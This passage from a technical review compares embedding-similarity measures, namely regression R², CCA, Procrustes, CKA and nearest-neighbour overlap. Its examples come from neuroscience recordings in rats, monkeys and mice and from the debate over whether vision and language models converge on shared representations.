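Binning averages out variation that doesn't depend on position and direction. Suppose one coordinate of each rat's embedding consists of a shared position signal and independent noise of equal variance. Comparing single moments matched by position would give an R² of 0.25. If each bin averages 50 moments, the noise variance falls to a fiftieth and R² rises to 0.96. An R² of 0.943 between bin averages is therefore compatible with large differences between the rats' embeddings at single moments. Neighbouring bins also tend to have similar averages, and smooth curves can agree for reasons unrelated to the brain.

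The labels matter more. The researchers trained CEBRA-Behaviour on position and direction, then used the same two variables to pair the rats. They prove in the supplement that, under suitable conditions, training with a label recovers the label up to a linear map and a shift. All four rats had the same kind of label, so successful training would make their embeddings agree even if their brains represented the track in quite different ways.

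The labels alone cannot produce the map, though. When the researchers shuffled them, the embedding lost its structure, and the median error in decoding a rat's position from it rose from 5.8 to 44.7 centimetres. So the score of 0.943 is good evidence that each rat's neurons carry information about position and direction, but weaker evidence that the rats share a geometry. CEBRA-Time's score of 0.771 is more informative about shared geometry because CEBRA-Time was trained without the labels.

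Another comparison in the same study avoids part of this problem. The researchers embedded recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had watched the same film, so they could pair the points by video frame without binning. They trained on features of the film and combined two recording techniques in joint models. Consistency was significantly higher between two sets of neurons from the primary visual cortex than between that area and other areas. Shared labels and joint training would raise both scores, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone.

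The methods also differed in number of dimensions, with three for CEBRA and two for the others. Schneider and colleagues justify this by noting that CEBRA's points all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, which is two-dimensional. Three was also the smallest number of dimensions they considered usable for CEBRA. Their way of counting dimensions is fair, but a linear regression still uses all three coordinates. The third is a nonlinear function of the other two, so a linear function of those two cannot replace it. CEBRA therefore has an extra predictor when it is the source and an extra column to predict when it is the target, so the third dimension could raise or lower its R² overall.

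They also note that more dimensions can give CEBRA higher consistency. They trained all the other methods with two, so it is unclear whether a third dimension would have helped t-SNE or UMAP too. A fairer test might try every method with several numbers of dimensions. CEBRA can also use ordinary distances instead of a sphere, as it did in the simulation, so every method could be compared in two unrestricted dimensions.

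Tuning may have raised some scores too. The researchers chose settings for CEBRA, UMAP and t-SNE that gave high consistency between runs, and settings for conv-pi-VAE that gave high consistency between rats. They tuned autoLFADS for how well it predicted spikes, which may have put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. Choosing settings by consistency can also favour embeddings that are consistent because they leave out detail. In one later comparison, the researchers guarded against this by measuring consistency only once the error in decoding the first rat's position had fallen below 7 centimetres.

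### Making the permitted map explicit

iTuna, a Python package for checking whether repeated training gives consistent embeddings, requires the analyst to name the permitted map. In its demonstration with one of the rat recordings, the setting is a linear map with an intercept. The software trains five CEBRA-Time models from different random seeds, fits the map between pairs of models, and scores each direction separately. A reader can see from the code which differences the score ignores.

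The demonstration also splits the recording in time. The models train on the first 80%, and the software calculates separate consistency scores for that part and the remaining 20%. If the second score is much lower, the networks agree less on new moments than on those they trained on. The second score is fully held out only if the linear map is also fitted on the first part. With three dimensions and thousands of moments, refitting the map on the last 20% would probably change the score little, but with few points it could make a poor match look good.

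The guide suggests that a score above 0.9 generally indicates reliable embeddings. That threshold is not adjusted for the number of dimensions or the chance baseline. The demonstration also enables the "include_diagonal" option. If this option adds each model's perfect match with itself to the average, five of the 25 comparisons are always 1, and a mean of 0.875 between different models becomes 0.9. An analyst using the threshold would do better to average only the 20 comparisons between different models.

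## Canonical correlation analysis: motor-cortex trajectories from different animals

Unlike linear regression, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by stretching either embedding. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, used it to compare brain activity in different animals. Each monkey's brain is wired differently, and electrodes record a different sample of neurons in each, so researchers can't match the neurons one to one. The team asked whether monkeys that make the same movement share the same latent dynamics, meaning the few dominant patterns of joint activity and how they change over time.

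Three monkeys moved a handle to steer a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it. Electrodes in the motor cortex picked up between 54 and 345 units per session, where a unit is a single neuron or a small group of neurons whose signals one electrode can't separate. The 21 sessions gave 126 pairs in which the two sessions came from different monkeys.

### From spikes to a single score

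The researchers processed each pair of sessions in five steps:

1. Count each unit's spikes in bins of 30 milliseconds, take square roots and smooth the result over time.
2. Pick 15 successful trials at random for each target, and keep the stretch from 50 milliseconds before the movement starts to 400 milliseconds after.
3. Reduce each session to its first ten principal components, which hold about 60% of the variance.
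4. Lay the trials end to end so that matching rows of the two tables have the same target.
5. Align the tables by CCA and average the four highest canonical correlations.

Each table has ten columns and about 1,800 rows (8 targets × 15 trials × 15 time bins). Row i represents the same target and moment of the movement in both monkeys, but the trials for each target are paired at random. The two embeddings can therefore agree only on activity that depends on the target and the time since the movement began, and activity specific to a single trial counts as noise.

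To interpret the scores, Safaie and colleagues estimated a ceiling and a floor. For the ceiling, they split the trials of one session into two random subsets, aligned them, repeated this 1,000 times and took the 99th percentile of the scores. This ceiling is hard to reach because both subsets come from the same neurons and the 99th percentile is close to the highest score from any split. For the floor, they shuffled the targets and took each 450-millisecond window from a random moment during or between trials.

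They plot the correlations instead of listing them, and describe those between monkeys as nearly as high as the ceiling and far above the floor. Four mice that reached for a joystick in one of two positions also showed preserved dynamics, but with lower correlations. The mice moved less uniformly than the monkeys. Across both species, pairs of sessions with more similar movements had more similar neural activity.

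### What the floor leaves open

The floor, made from random windows, removes both the match between targets and the match in timing. Many neurons in the motor cortex become more active around any reach, whatever its direction. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, call this part of the activity condition-independent. If two monkeys shared only this rise and fall, their correlations would still exceed the floor. Smooth signals can also correlate by chance, which a later section covers.

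Safaie and colleagues ran other controls that narrow the possible explanations. In a second task, monkeys made sequences of reaches to random places, and the researchers matched as many as 29 kinds of reach by starting point and direction. Shuffling only the kinds of reach lowered the correlations, so part of the agreement depends on the particular movement and not just on its timing. Artificial data that had the same covariances as the recordings but were otherwise random also gave significantly lower correlations.

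The researchers then tested whether the layout of the targets alone could explain the result. If each monkey's brain had one activity pattern per target, arranged in a ring like the targets, CCA could align the two rings. They averaged each trial over time, fitted the alignment maps to these averages and applied the maps to the full trajectories. The averages aligned well, but the trajectories correlated much less than when CCA aligned them directly.

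The researchers also tested the alignment on a task it was not fitted to. They trained a decoder, a neural network that predicts hand position from neural activity, on one monkey's aligned trajectories and tested it on another's. Its accuracy approached that of a decoder trained and tested on the same monkey. The accuracy hardly changed in a stricter version that used separate trials to fit the alignment, train the decoder and test it.

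The similarity between animals would mean little if any two systems that produce the same movement had to have the same dynamics. To test this, the researchers trained artificial recurrent networks to make the monkeys' reaches, and penalised some of them for high canonical correlations with a network trained earlier. The penalised networks still reached accurately, but their dynamics matched the earlier network's less closely. This shows that different dynamics can produce the same reach, but not how often they would without a penalty.

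Agreement between animals may also depend on how they solve a task. *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that agreement between monkeys fell when a decoding analysis suggested they used different memory strategies.

### The algorithm

CCA looks for a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the paired points correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The procedure in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* finds all of them at once:

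1. Centre both embeddings.
2. Compute the QR decompositions X = Q₁R₁ and Y = Q₂R₂. The columns of Q₁ have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the columns of X. R₁ is a square matrix that rebuilds X from them. Q₂ and R₂ do the same for Y.
3. Take the singular value decomposition Q₁ᵀQ₂ = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, from highest to lowest.
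4. Multiply X by R₁⁻¹U and Y by R₂⁻¹V to obtain the aligned embeddings.

The inverses exist if no column of X or Y is a linear combination of the others in the same table.

We can see why the singular values are the correlations by writing the points' coordinates along any direction a in X as Xa = Q₁R₁a = Q₁u, where u = R₁a. Similarly, the coordinates along a direction b in Y are Q₂v, where v = R₂b. Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ doesn't change a vector's length, so if u and v have length 1, the correlation between the two sets of coordinates is uᵀ(Q₁ᵀQ₂)v. Its largest possible value is the first singular value of Q₁ᵀQ₂, and the remaining singular values are the largest correlations that later pairs of directions can reach.

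A Procrustes fit also uses a singular value decomposition, but of XᵀY. The only difference is that CCA first replaces X and Y with Q₁ and Q₂. This step, called whitening, removes all differences in variance between directions. Stretching or shearing X changes R₁, but the columns still span the same space, so Q₁ can at most rotate or reflect, and the canonical correlations stay the same.

Suppose X has three uncorrelated columns that hold 90%, 9% and 1% of its variance, and Y has three uncorrelated columns with the same variances. In the first case, the first column of Y equals the first column of X, and the other columns of Y are unrelated to X. In the second, only the third column of Y is related to X, and it equals the third column of X. The canonical correlations are 1, 0 and 0 in both cases, with a mean of 0.33. The Procrustes correlation r and the regression R² are both 0.90 in the first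 case and 0.01 in the second. So CCA gives a direction with 1% of the variance the same weight as one with 90%.

Safaie and colleagues limited this effect by reducing each session to ten principal components. The analysis then ignores directions beyond the tenth and gives the first ten equal weight. The number of components therefore determines how directions are weighted, and the researchers checked that their result held for a range of choices between 2 and 19.

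### How CCA relates to regression

The exact relation between the two scores is simple. Split Y into its principal components, and let wⱼ be the share of Y's variance in component j and Rⱼ² the share of that component that X explains. Then the regression R² is

w₁R₁² + w₂R₂² + …,

while the mean of the squared canonical correlations, for embeddings with the same number of columns, is the plain average of R₁², R₂² and so on. Both scores use the same regressions, and they differ only in whether large components of the target count for more.

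Unlike the regression R², the canonical correlations don't depend on which embedding comes first. For the square whose second coordinate was only faintly present in Y, with noise, R² was above 0.99 for predicting Y and about 0.75 for predicting X. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.71 in either direction, and the mean of their squares is 0.75. The lower correlation reveals the damage to the second coordinate, which hardly affects the R² for predicting Y. But CCA alone can't show that this coordinate has almost vanished from Y.

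### Ten correlations, several verdicts

CCA returns a list of correlations, which researchers summarise in different ways. Suppose one pair of embeddings has four canonical correlations of 0.95 and six of 0.2, and another pair has ten of 0.6. The first pair scores higher on the mean of the top four (0.95 to 0.60), but the second scores higher on the mean of all ten (0.60 to 0.50). The first pair scores slightly higher on the mean square (0.39 to 0.36), because squaring shrinks low correlations proportionally more than high ones.

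The mean of the top four correlations can show whether two embeddings have anything substantial in common, but not how much they fail to share. It also tends to rise with the number of components, since adding columns can never lower the highest correlations on the fitted points. A score from 19 components therefore needs a floor computed with 19 components. Safaie and colleagues summarised the ceiling, the floor and the comparisons between animals in the same way, which keeps the three comparable.

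The choice of summary affects the result in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (Bu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses CCA to test which artificial network best resembles a monkey's motor cortex. Each network had 100 units and controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Some networks first learned to reach between many points on a grid, as a young animal might, and then performed the eight-target task without further training. Others learned only the eight-target task, with either one layout or twelve. The researchers averaged the activity over trials, kept ten principal components, and compared the networks with five sessions from each of two monkeys.

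The score is the area under the curve of all ten canonical correlations. A perfect match gives 9 or 10, depending on how the software computes the area.

| Compared with the monkey's recordings | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey recordings (baseline) | 7.40 | 7.27 |
| Network trained on a 25-point grid | 7.54 | 7.15 |
| Network trained on a 15-point grid | 7.46 | 7.13 |
| Network trained on an 8-point grid | 7.06 | 6.64 |
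| Network trained on twelve target layouts | 6.92 | 6.46 |
| Network trained on one target layout | 6.24 | 5.85 |

For Monkey C, all the networks were close to the baseline on the first three canonical correlations but diverged on the rest. The mean of the top three would have shown little effect of training. With all ten included, the networks trained on denser grids scored higher. Bu and colleagues suggest that the networks trained only on the eight-target task learned its basic structure, while the later dimensions of the monkeys' activity contain richer information.

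For Monkey C, the best network scored slightly higher than the monkey baseline, though not significantly. A network can reach this baseline even if part of its signal is wrong, because recordings contain noise and the researchers switched off the networks' noise for testing. If 80% of the variance in a recorded signal is reproducible, two recordings of it correlate at 0.80, but a noiseless network with the right signal would correlate with either recording at 0.89. The ranking of the networks is more reliable, because all of them had this advantage.

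The ranking also doesn't depend on CCA's ability to stretch the trajectories. Bu and colleagues separately compared the rules by which each system moves from one state to the next, allowing only a rotation or reflection, and the networks ranked in the same order. In a task with two reaches in a row, however, networks trained on that task from scratch scored better on both measures than those that had first learned single reaches.

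### Is the freedom excessive?

Comparisons between different brains should ignore the scale of each direction, because the variance of a pattern depends partly on how many of the recorded neurons take part in it. If an array records twice as many neurons that carry the same signal equally strongly, the variance along that direction doubles even though nothing in the brain has changed. A Procrustes fit would count this sampling difference as disagreement.

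Because CCA ignores scale, it also doesn't show which neurons carry a pattern or how strongly. Zhao and Schieber recorded from neurons in the premotor cortex of three monkeys as they grasped and manipulated four objects, and from the same neurons as the monkeys watched a person do so. The combinations of neurons that best distinguished the four objects mostly differed between doing and watching. CCA could still partly align the trajectories, because the relations among the four actions were somewhat similar in both situations. Whether the two situations agree depends on whether we compare the neurons or the relations among the actions.

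The case against CCA comes mainly from work on artificial networks. Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA gives tiny components the same weight as large ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much this matters. They argued that a good measure should react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't.

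They first tried two simple checks on BERT, a text model from 2018 that was then standard. They compared three measures:

- Projection-weighted CCA is a weighted mean of the canonical correlations that gives more weight to directions that account for more of one embedding. Ding and colleagues concentrated on it because it did far better than the mean or the mean square.
- Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed, compares the tables of dot products between all pairs of items.
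- Orthogonal Procrustes distance, after rescaling both embeddings to the same size.

The first check compared BERT models trained from different random seeds, on the assumption that the same layer should be similar in both. By projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than one model's seventh layer was from any of its other layers. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers three steps away in the same model. With Procrustes, the layers had to be four or five steps away for this to be true.

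For the second check, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two seeds. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% with all components, and guessing would give 50%.

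| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CCA did best on this check, so it is not the worst measure in every case. It is sensitive to small components, which helps when they matter but makes it less reliable when they are noise.

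Ding and colleagues then turned the checks into a benchmark with 30,480 examples. They usually took the most accurate embedding in each set as the reference, then ranked the others by their distance from it and by how much their accuracy differed. A distance measure scored well if the two rankings agreed. One test used all 12 layers of ten BERT models, where accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed. CCA and CKA each had weaknesses, while Procrustes did consistently well. In one difficult set, which concerned accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

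The three-column example suggests why Procrustes did well. When Y copies only the column with 90% of the variance, linear CKA is 0.99. When Y copies only the column with 1%, it is 0.0001. In this example, CKA weights a matching direction in proportion to its squared variance, Procrustes weights it in proportion to its variance, and unweighted CCA weights all matching directions equally. CKA therefore gives almost no weight to anything outside the largest components. CCA gives a lot of weight to hundreds of small components that may differ from seed to seed, and projection weighting reduces this problem without removing it. Procrustes gives small components more weight than CKA does and less than CCA does.

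A defender of CCA could reply that a linear probe, like a network's next layer, can undo any stretch by adjusting its coefficients. A stretch that increases the Procrustes distance may therefore not affect the accuracy used as the benchmark's standard.

The reply is correct for an ideal readout, but real ones have limited data and noise. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, and a column scaled down to a tenth of its size needs a coefficient ten times as large, which usually makes the penalty a hundred times as large. Noise that enters after the embedding also obscures a weak signal sooner than a strong one. More importantly, a readout that can use any direction doesn't use them all equally. A probe for two classes reads a single direction, whereas a layer of the larger BERT model has 768. Two layers can support the same probe and still differ in most of their small components.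 Variance is an imperfect guide to which directions matter, but weighting them equally assumes that they all do.

These results don't carry over directly to low-dimensional embeddings. Ding and colleagues compared whole layers, which in BERT have 512 or 768 units. Such layers have many small components that can differ, and their canonical correlations also rise by chance when there are few points. Reducing the data to ten principal components first removes most of those components. When Safaie and colleagues repeated their main analysis with Procrustes instead of CCA, they found largely similar agreement between monkeys, so their conclusion about reaching movements doesn't depend on CCA's ability to stretch the data.

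## Nearest-neighbour overlap: comparing vision and language models

Unlike Procrustes, regression and CCA, neighbour overlap needs no alignment map, so it can compare embeddings as different as those of pictures and captions. In 2024 Huh and colleagues used it to argue for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from images or text. Part of their evidence was that stronger language models agreed more closely with vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked how much of that increase came from the scoring method.

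They paired 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Seventeen vision models processed the images and twelve language models processed the captions, which gives 204 pairs of models. Each layer of a network produces its own embedding, so the researchers scored every layer of one model against every layer of the other and kept the highest score, as Huh and colleagues had done. For neighbour overlap, they set k to 10.

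These embeddings have from about 200 to about 8,000 dimensions. Neighbour overlap works the same way in two or three dimensions, with the same chance baseline. Picking the best of many comparisons also inflates scores in any number of dimensions. Some other measures are inflated by high dimensionality, but this hardly affects two- or three-dimensional embeddings with many points.

### Comparing two lists

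For each point i, the analyst lists its k nearest neighbours in X and in Y, leaving out the point itself. Neighbour overlap is the average share of the list that the two have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The Jaccard variant divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct points across the two lists. If the lists share s points, it gives s/(2k − s) instead of s/k, so lists with half their entries in common score 0.33 instead of 0.5.

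Suppose X places five points at a (0, 0), b (1, 0), c (0, 2), d (6, 0) and e (6, 3). Y is the same except that c has moved to (6, 1). With k = 2, the lists are:

| Point | Nearest two in X | Nearest two in Y | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | b, d | 1 | 1/3 |
| b | a, c | a, d | 1 | 1/3 |
| c | a, b | d, e | 0 | 0 |
| d | e, b | c, e | 1 | 1/3 |
| e | d, b | c, d | 1 | 1/3 |

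The lists share 4 of 10 entries, so the overlap is 0.40, and the mean Jaccard score is 0.27. Only c moved, but every list changed, because c dropped off the lists of its old neighbours and joined those of its new ones.

### What unrelated embeddings score

Take one point and its k neighbours in X. If Y has no relation to X, the point's list in Y is a random choice of k from the other n − 1 points. Each neighbour from X then has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being on it. On average the lists share k × k/(n − 1) points, and dividing by k gives the chance baseline:

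k/(n − 1)

The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, because each neighbour list always holds k of the n − 1 other points, whether the distances come from two coordinates or 8,000.

In the five-point example, the baseline is 2/4, or 0.50, so an overlap of 0.40 is below chance even though four of the five points did not move. The Jaccard score is also below its chance level of 0.39.

With 1,024 points and k = 10, the baseline is 0.0098. A formula from Gröger and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.031 for a single point's overlap under chance. If the points were independent, the average over all of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so an overlap of 0.02 would be about ten standard deviations above chance. That would be strong evidence that the embeddings are related, but the relation would be very weak, since 98% of the neighbours would still differ. The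 points aren't fully independent, because each appears on several lists, so a permutation test is safer than this calculation.

Linear CKA's chance baseline, by contrast, depends on the embeddings' effective dimensions. Linear CKA multiplies matching entries of the two centred tables of dot products, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of the product of the tables' sums of squares. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, its score for wide, unrelated embeddings approached 0.8. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average score after shuffling as √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of points and P is an embedding's effective dimension. P is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and d if it is spread evenly over d directions. It is at most 2 for a scatterplot, so two scatterplots of 1,024 points have a CKA baseline of at most 0.002.

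### Choosing k

The choice of k can change the verdict, as the five-point example shows:

| k | Overlap | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

At k = n − 1, each point's neighbour list contains every other point, so the overlap is always 1. At k = 1, the overlap depends only on each point's nearest neighbour, which small errors can easily change.

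What counts as small depends on n. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 10 was 0.135 in the original collection and 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. When k was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap remained stable.

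The 15 million items came from a different dataset, so the content changed along with the size. The change in content probably doesn't explain the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Koepke and colleagues suggest that vision and language models agree only on coarse categories. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles available. In a large one, the nearest images may show cars in the same pose, while the nearest captions describe the same model of car.

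An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical embeddings would agree at every scale, so an overlap far above chance doesn't establish convergence.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384. At k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell less for pairs of vision models and hardly at all for language models that differed only in their training seed. When k/n was the same, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. Overlaps from datasets of different sizes are therefore easier to compare at equal k/n than at equal k.

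### Ties and uneven density

Ties arise when points coincide or when coordinates take only a few values. The baseline above assumes that the software breaks them at random. If it picks the lowest row number in both embeddings, tied points can get similar neighbour lists just because both tables list the rows in the same order.

Near-duplicates are a related problem because two almost identical photographs with almost identical captions will be neighbours in most embeddings. This raises the overlap but is little evidence that the rest of the layout agrees. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates, but most of the matches they illustrate from the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filtering missed.

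With a fixed k, a point's neighbourhood also covers a small area where points are dense and a large one where they are sparse. In a dense cluster, slight noise can replace most of a point's neighbours without visibly changing the plot. An outlier's ten nearest neighbours may all be far away. The score gives both kinds of point the same weight.

The problem is worse if only one embedding is dense. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added images, an image's nearest neighbours became more likely to be other images of the same prompt, while the prompt's nearest neighbours were still other prompts. The overlap fell, even when they counted any image of the right prompt as a match. A variant that adapts k to the density around each point remained stable. Its two neighbour lists can differ in length, so it uses the Jaccard formula.

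### What the lists leave out

Neighbour overlap uses distances only to decide which points are on each list. A neighbour counts the same whether it is first or tenth, and a fall to eleventh place lowers the score as much as a fall to thousandth. Trustworthiness and continuity, which the next section covers, take the size of the fall into account.

The arrangement of distant groups may not affect the overlap either. Suppose a plot has 20 well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At k = 10, all of a point's nearest neighbours are in its own cluster, so swapping, rotating or reflecting individual clusters leaves the overlap at 1. At k = 60, every list must include points from other clusters, so the arrangement starts to matter.

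Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, give examples where neighbour-based scores have an advantage over CKA. They tested scores that, like plain overlap, use each point's nearest neighbours, but they didn't test plain overlap itself. In one test, they changed only the gap between two clouds of points. CKA gave a low score, while the neighbour-based scores were higher and settled at a constant value as the gap grew. In another, they placed 500 points on five concentric rings in the plane and merged the rings one by one. CKA did not rank the stages by how much had changed. Two neighbour-based scores ranked them well, though one did so only for small k.

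Insensitivity to a gap is an advantage for only some questions. Someone comparing how clearly two runs separate cats from dogs would want a measure that is sensitive to the gap.

### Correcting for the best layer pair

If one network has 24 layers and another has 32, there are 768 pairs of layers to score. The highest score will be well above average even if the networks are unrelated. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, it would be about three standard deviations above the mean. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the actual gap is smaller, but it still tends to grow with the number of layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so this effect can make models appear to converge as they grow.

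The same thing happens in two dimensions if an analyst makes ten UMAP plots of each network with different seeds and reports the best match among the 100 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
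3. Repeat step 2 K times. They recommend at least 200.
4. Sort T and the K shuffled maxima together from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, where T_max is the highest possible value of the measure, usually 1:

T_cal = max(0, (T − τ) / (T_max − τ))

For example, if T is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled maxima that are at least T) / (K + 1). For a single pair of embeddings, the procedure is the same except that there is no search over layers.

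The shuffled data must go through the same selection as the real data. Gröger and colleagues showed this by simulating unrelated networks. When they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with the number of layers. The rise disappeared when they calibrated the maximum itself.

### What happened to the trend

Gröger and colleagues then correlated each score with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration:

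| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They find little evidence that the global geometry converges too.

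The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs because the calculation is slow. The RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA for centred data, and its correlation on the same 48 pairs fell from 0.92 to 0.31. So the table doesn't show that Procrustes lost more of its trend than CKA.

A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, and all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly better than chance on both global and local measures. The dispute is therefore about whether global agreement grows with capability. The 204 pairs involve only twelve language models, so they provide less evidence about capability than 204 independent pairs would.

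The correlation for neighbour overlap hardly changes after calibration, partly because the chance baseline is about 0.01 for every pair of layers, so calibration subtracts nearly the same small amount from every score. This confirms that a network's width and depth had not inflated the trend much, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Gröger and colleagues mention two limitations. First, representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, so they report whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence and don't claim to prove convergence. Second, shuffling assumes that the items are exchangeable. If the images came in groups, such as several photographs of the same event, the shuffles would have to preserve the grouping, or the chance baseline could be too low.

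They also describe their hypothesis as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because a perfect match of the whole geometry preserves every neighbourhood. An imperfect match may not preserve them. In the earlier 13-item map, the Procrustes correlation was at least 0.95 however the nine inner items swapped places.

### Is the convergence really local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the effects of these two differences, the paper adds a global score that ignores distances. For each embedding, it links all n points into a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. In the five-point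 example, the trees share two of their four links.

After calibration, this score also generally rose with model capability, so You and colleagues conclude that convergence is not only local. But a spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the score mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap at k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but there is no established trend with model size.

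You et al. also made both scores sensitive to distance by giving a shared link less weight if its length differed between the embeddings. The trend weakened as they required the lengths to match more closely. This is informative for moderate requirements, but the strictest settings are extreme. Even at the middle of their three settings, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than 0.0001, and independently trained networks could hardly be expected to match that closely.

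Shi and colleagues question the calibration because the threshold for the best layer pair depends on the pair with the highest chance score, even if the best real match is elsewhere. Suppose the best match is between two layers with a chance score of 0.1, but other layers with a higher effective dimension reach 0.5 by chance. The threshold is then about 0.5, and the calibrated score understates the match. This problem affects CKA but not neighbour overlap, whose baseline is the same for all layers.

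In four families of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size as follows:

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the last, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is also limited, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each. For two-dimensional embeddings with many points, the problem nearly disappears because CKA's chance scores are all close to zero.

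Neighbour overlap can be sensitive to preprocessing. When Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values and scaled each row to length 1, as Huh and colleagues had, the correlation between overlap and model size at the middle layer was 0.84 in the BLOOMZ family. When they only scaled the rows, the correlation was −0.92. Calibration can't detect this dependence, because the shuffled data go through the same preprocessing.

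The original trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with DINOv2. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' own average did. On two older language benchmarks, the trend partly continued.

### Agreement and training data

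Two networks can also have low neighbour agreement because of their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets. They used a measure related to neighbour overlap, which takes each point's nearest neighbour in one embedding and finds its rank among the point's neighbours in the other. The score is zero if these ranks are spread evenly, as they would be by chance, and rises as they become more concentrated.

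For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between what two such networks learn. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data and a the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. For a above 1,

ρ = S / (S + 1/(a − 1)),

and for a below 1,

ρ = aS / (S + 1/(1 − a)).

With equal signal and noise (S = 1), ρ is 0.17 at a = 0.5, 0.09 at a = 1.1, 0.50 at a = 2 and 0.90 at a = 10. Agreement is lowest near a = 1, where the network has just enough free parameters to fit its training data exactly, noise included. Nonlinear networks and real datasets showed the same pattern, and less noise always increased agreement. But networks that agreed more did not always predict new data better, so high overlap between two training runs does not by itself show that either run went well.

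## Trustworthiness and continuity: two-dimensional maps of text collections

Unlike neighbour overlap, trustworthiness and continuity account for how far a neighbour moves in the ranking. Atzberger and colleagues used both scores to measure how much a map of a text collection changes between versions. Such a map shows each document as a dot, with similar documents close together. If the next version looks different, a reader who has learned the previous one has to learn the map again.

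They used three English collections: 18,846 newsgroup posts in 20 categories, 10,995 song lyrics in four, and 3,142 texts on seven subjects. They represented each collection in six ways, including plain word counts, BERT and topic models, which describe a document as a mix of a few topics. They drew the maps with four methods: multidimensional scaling, UMAP, t-SNE (which also works from neighbourhoods) and self-organising maps, which assign each document to a cell of a grid. Varying the settings and seeds gave 38,941 maps.

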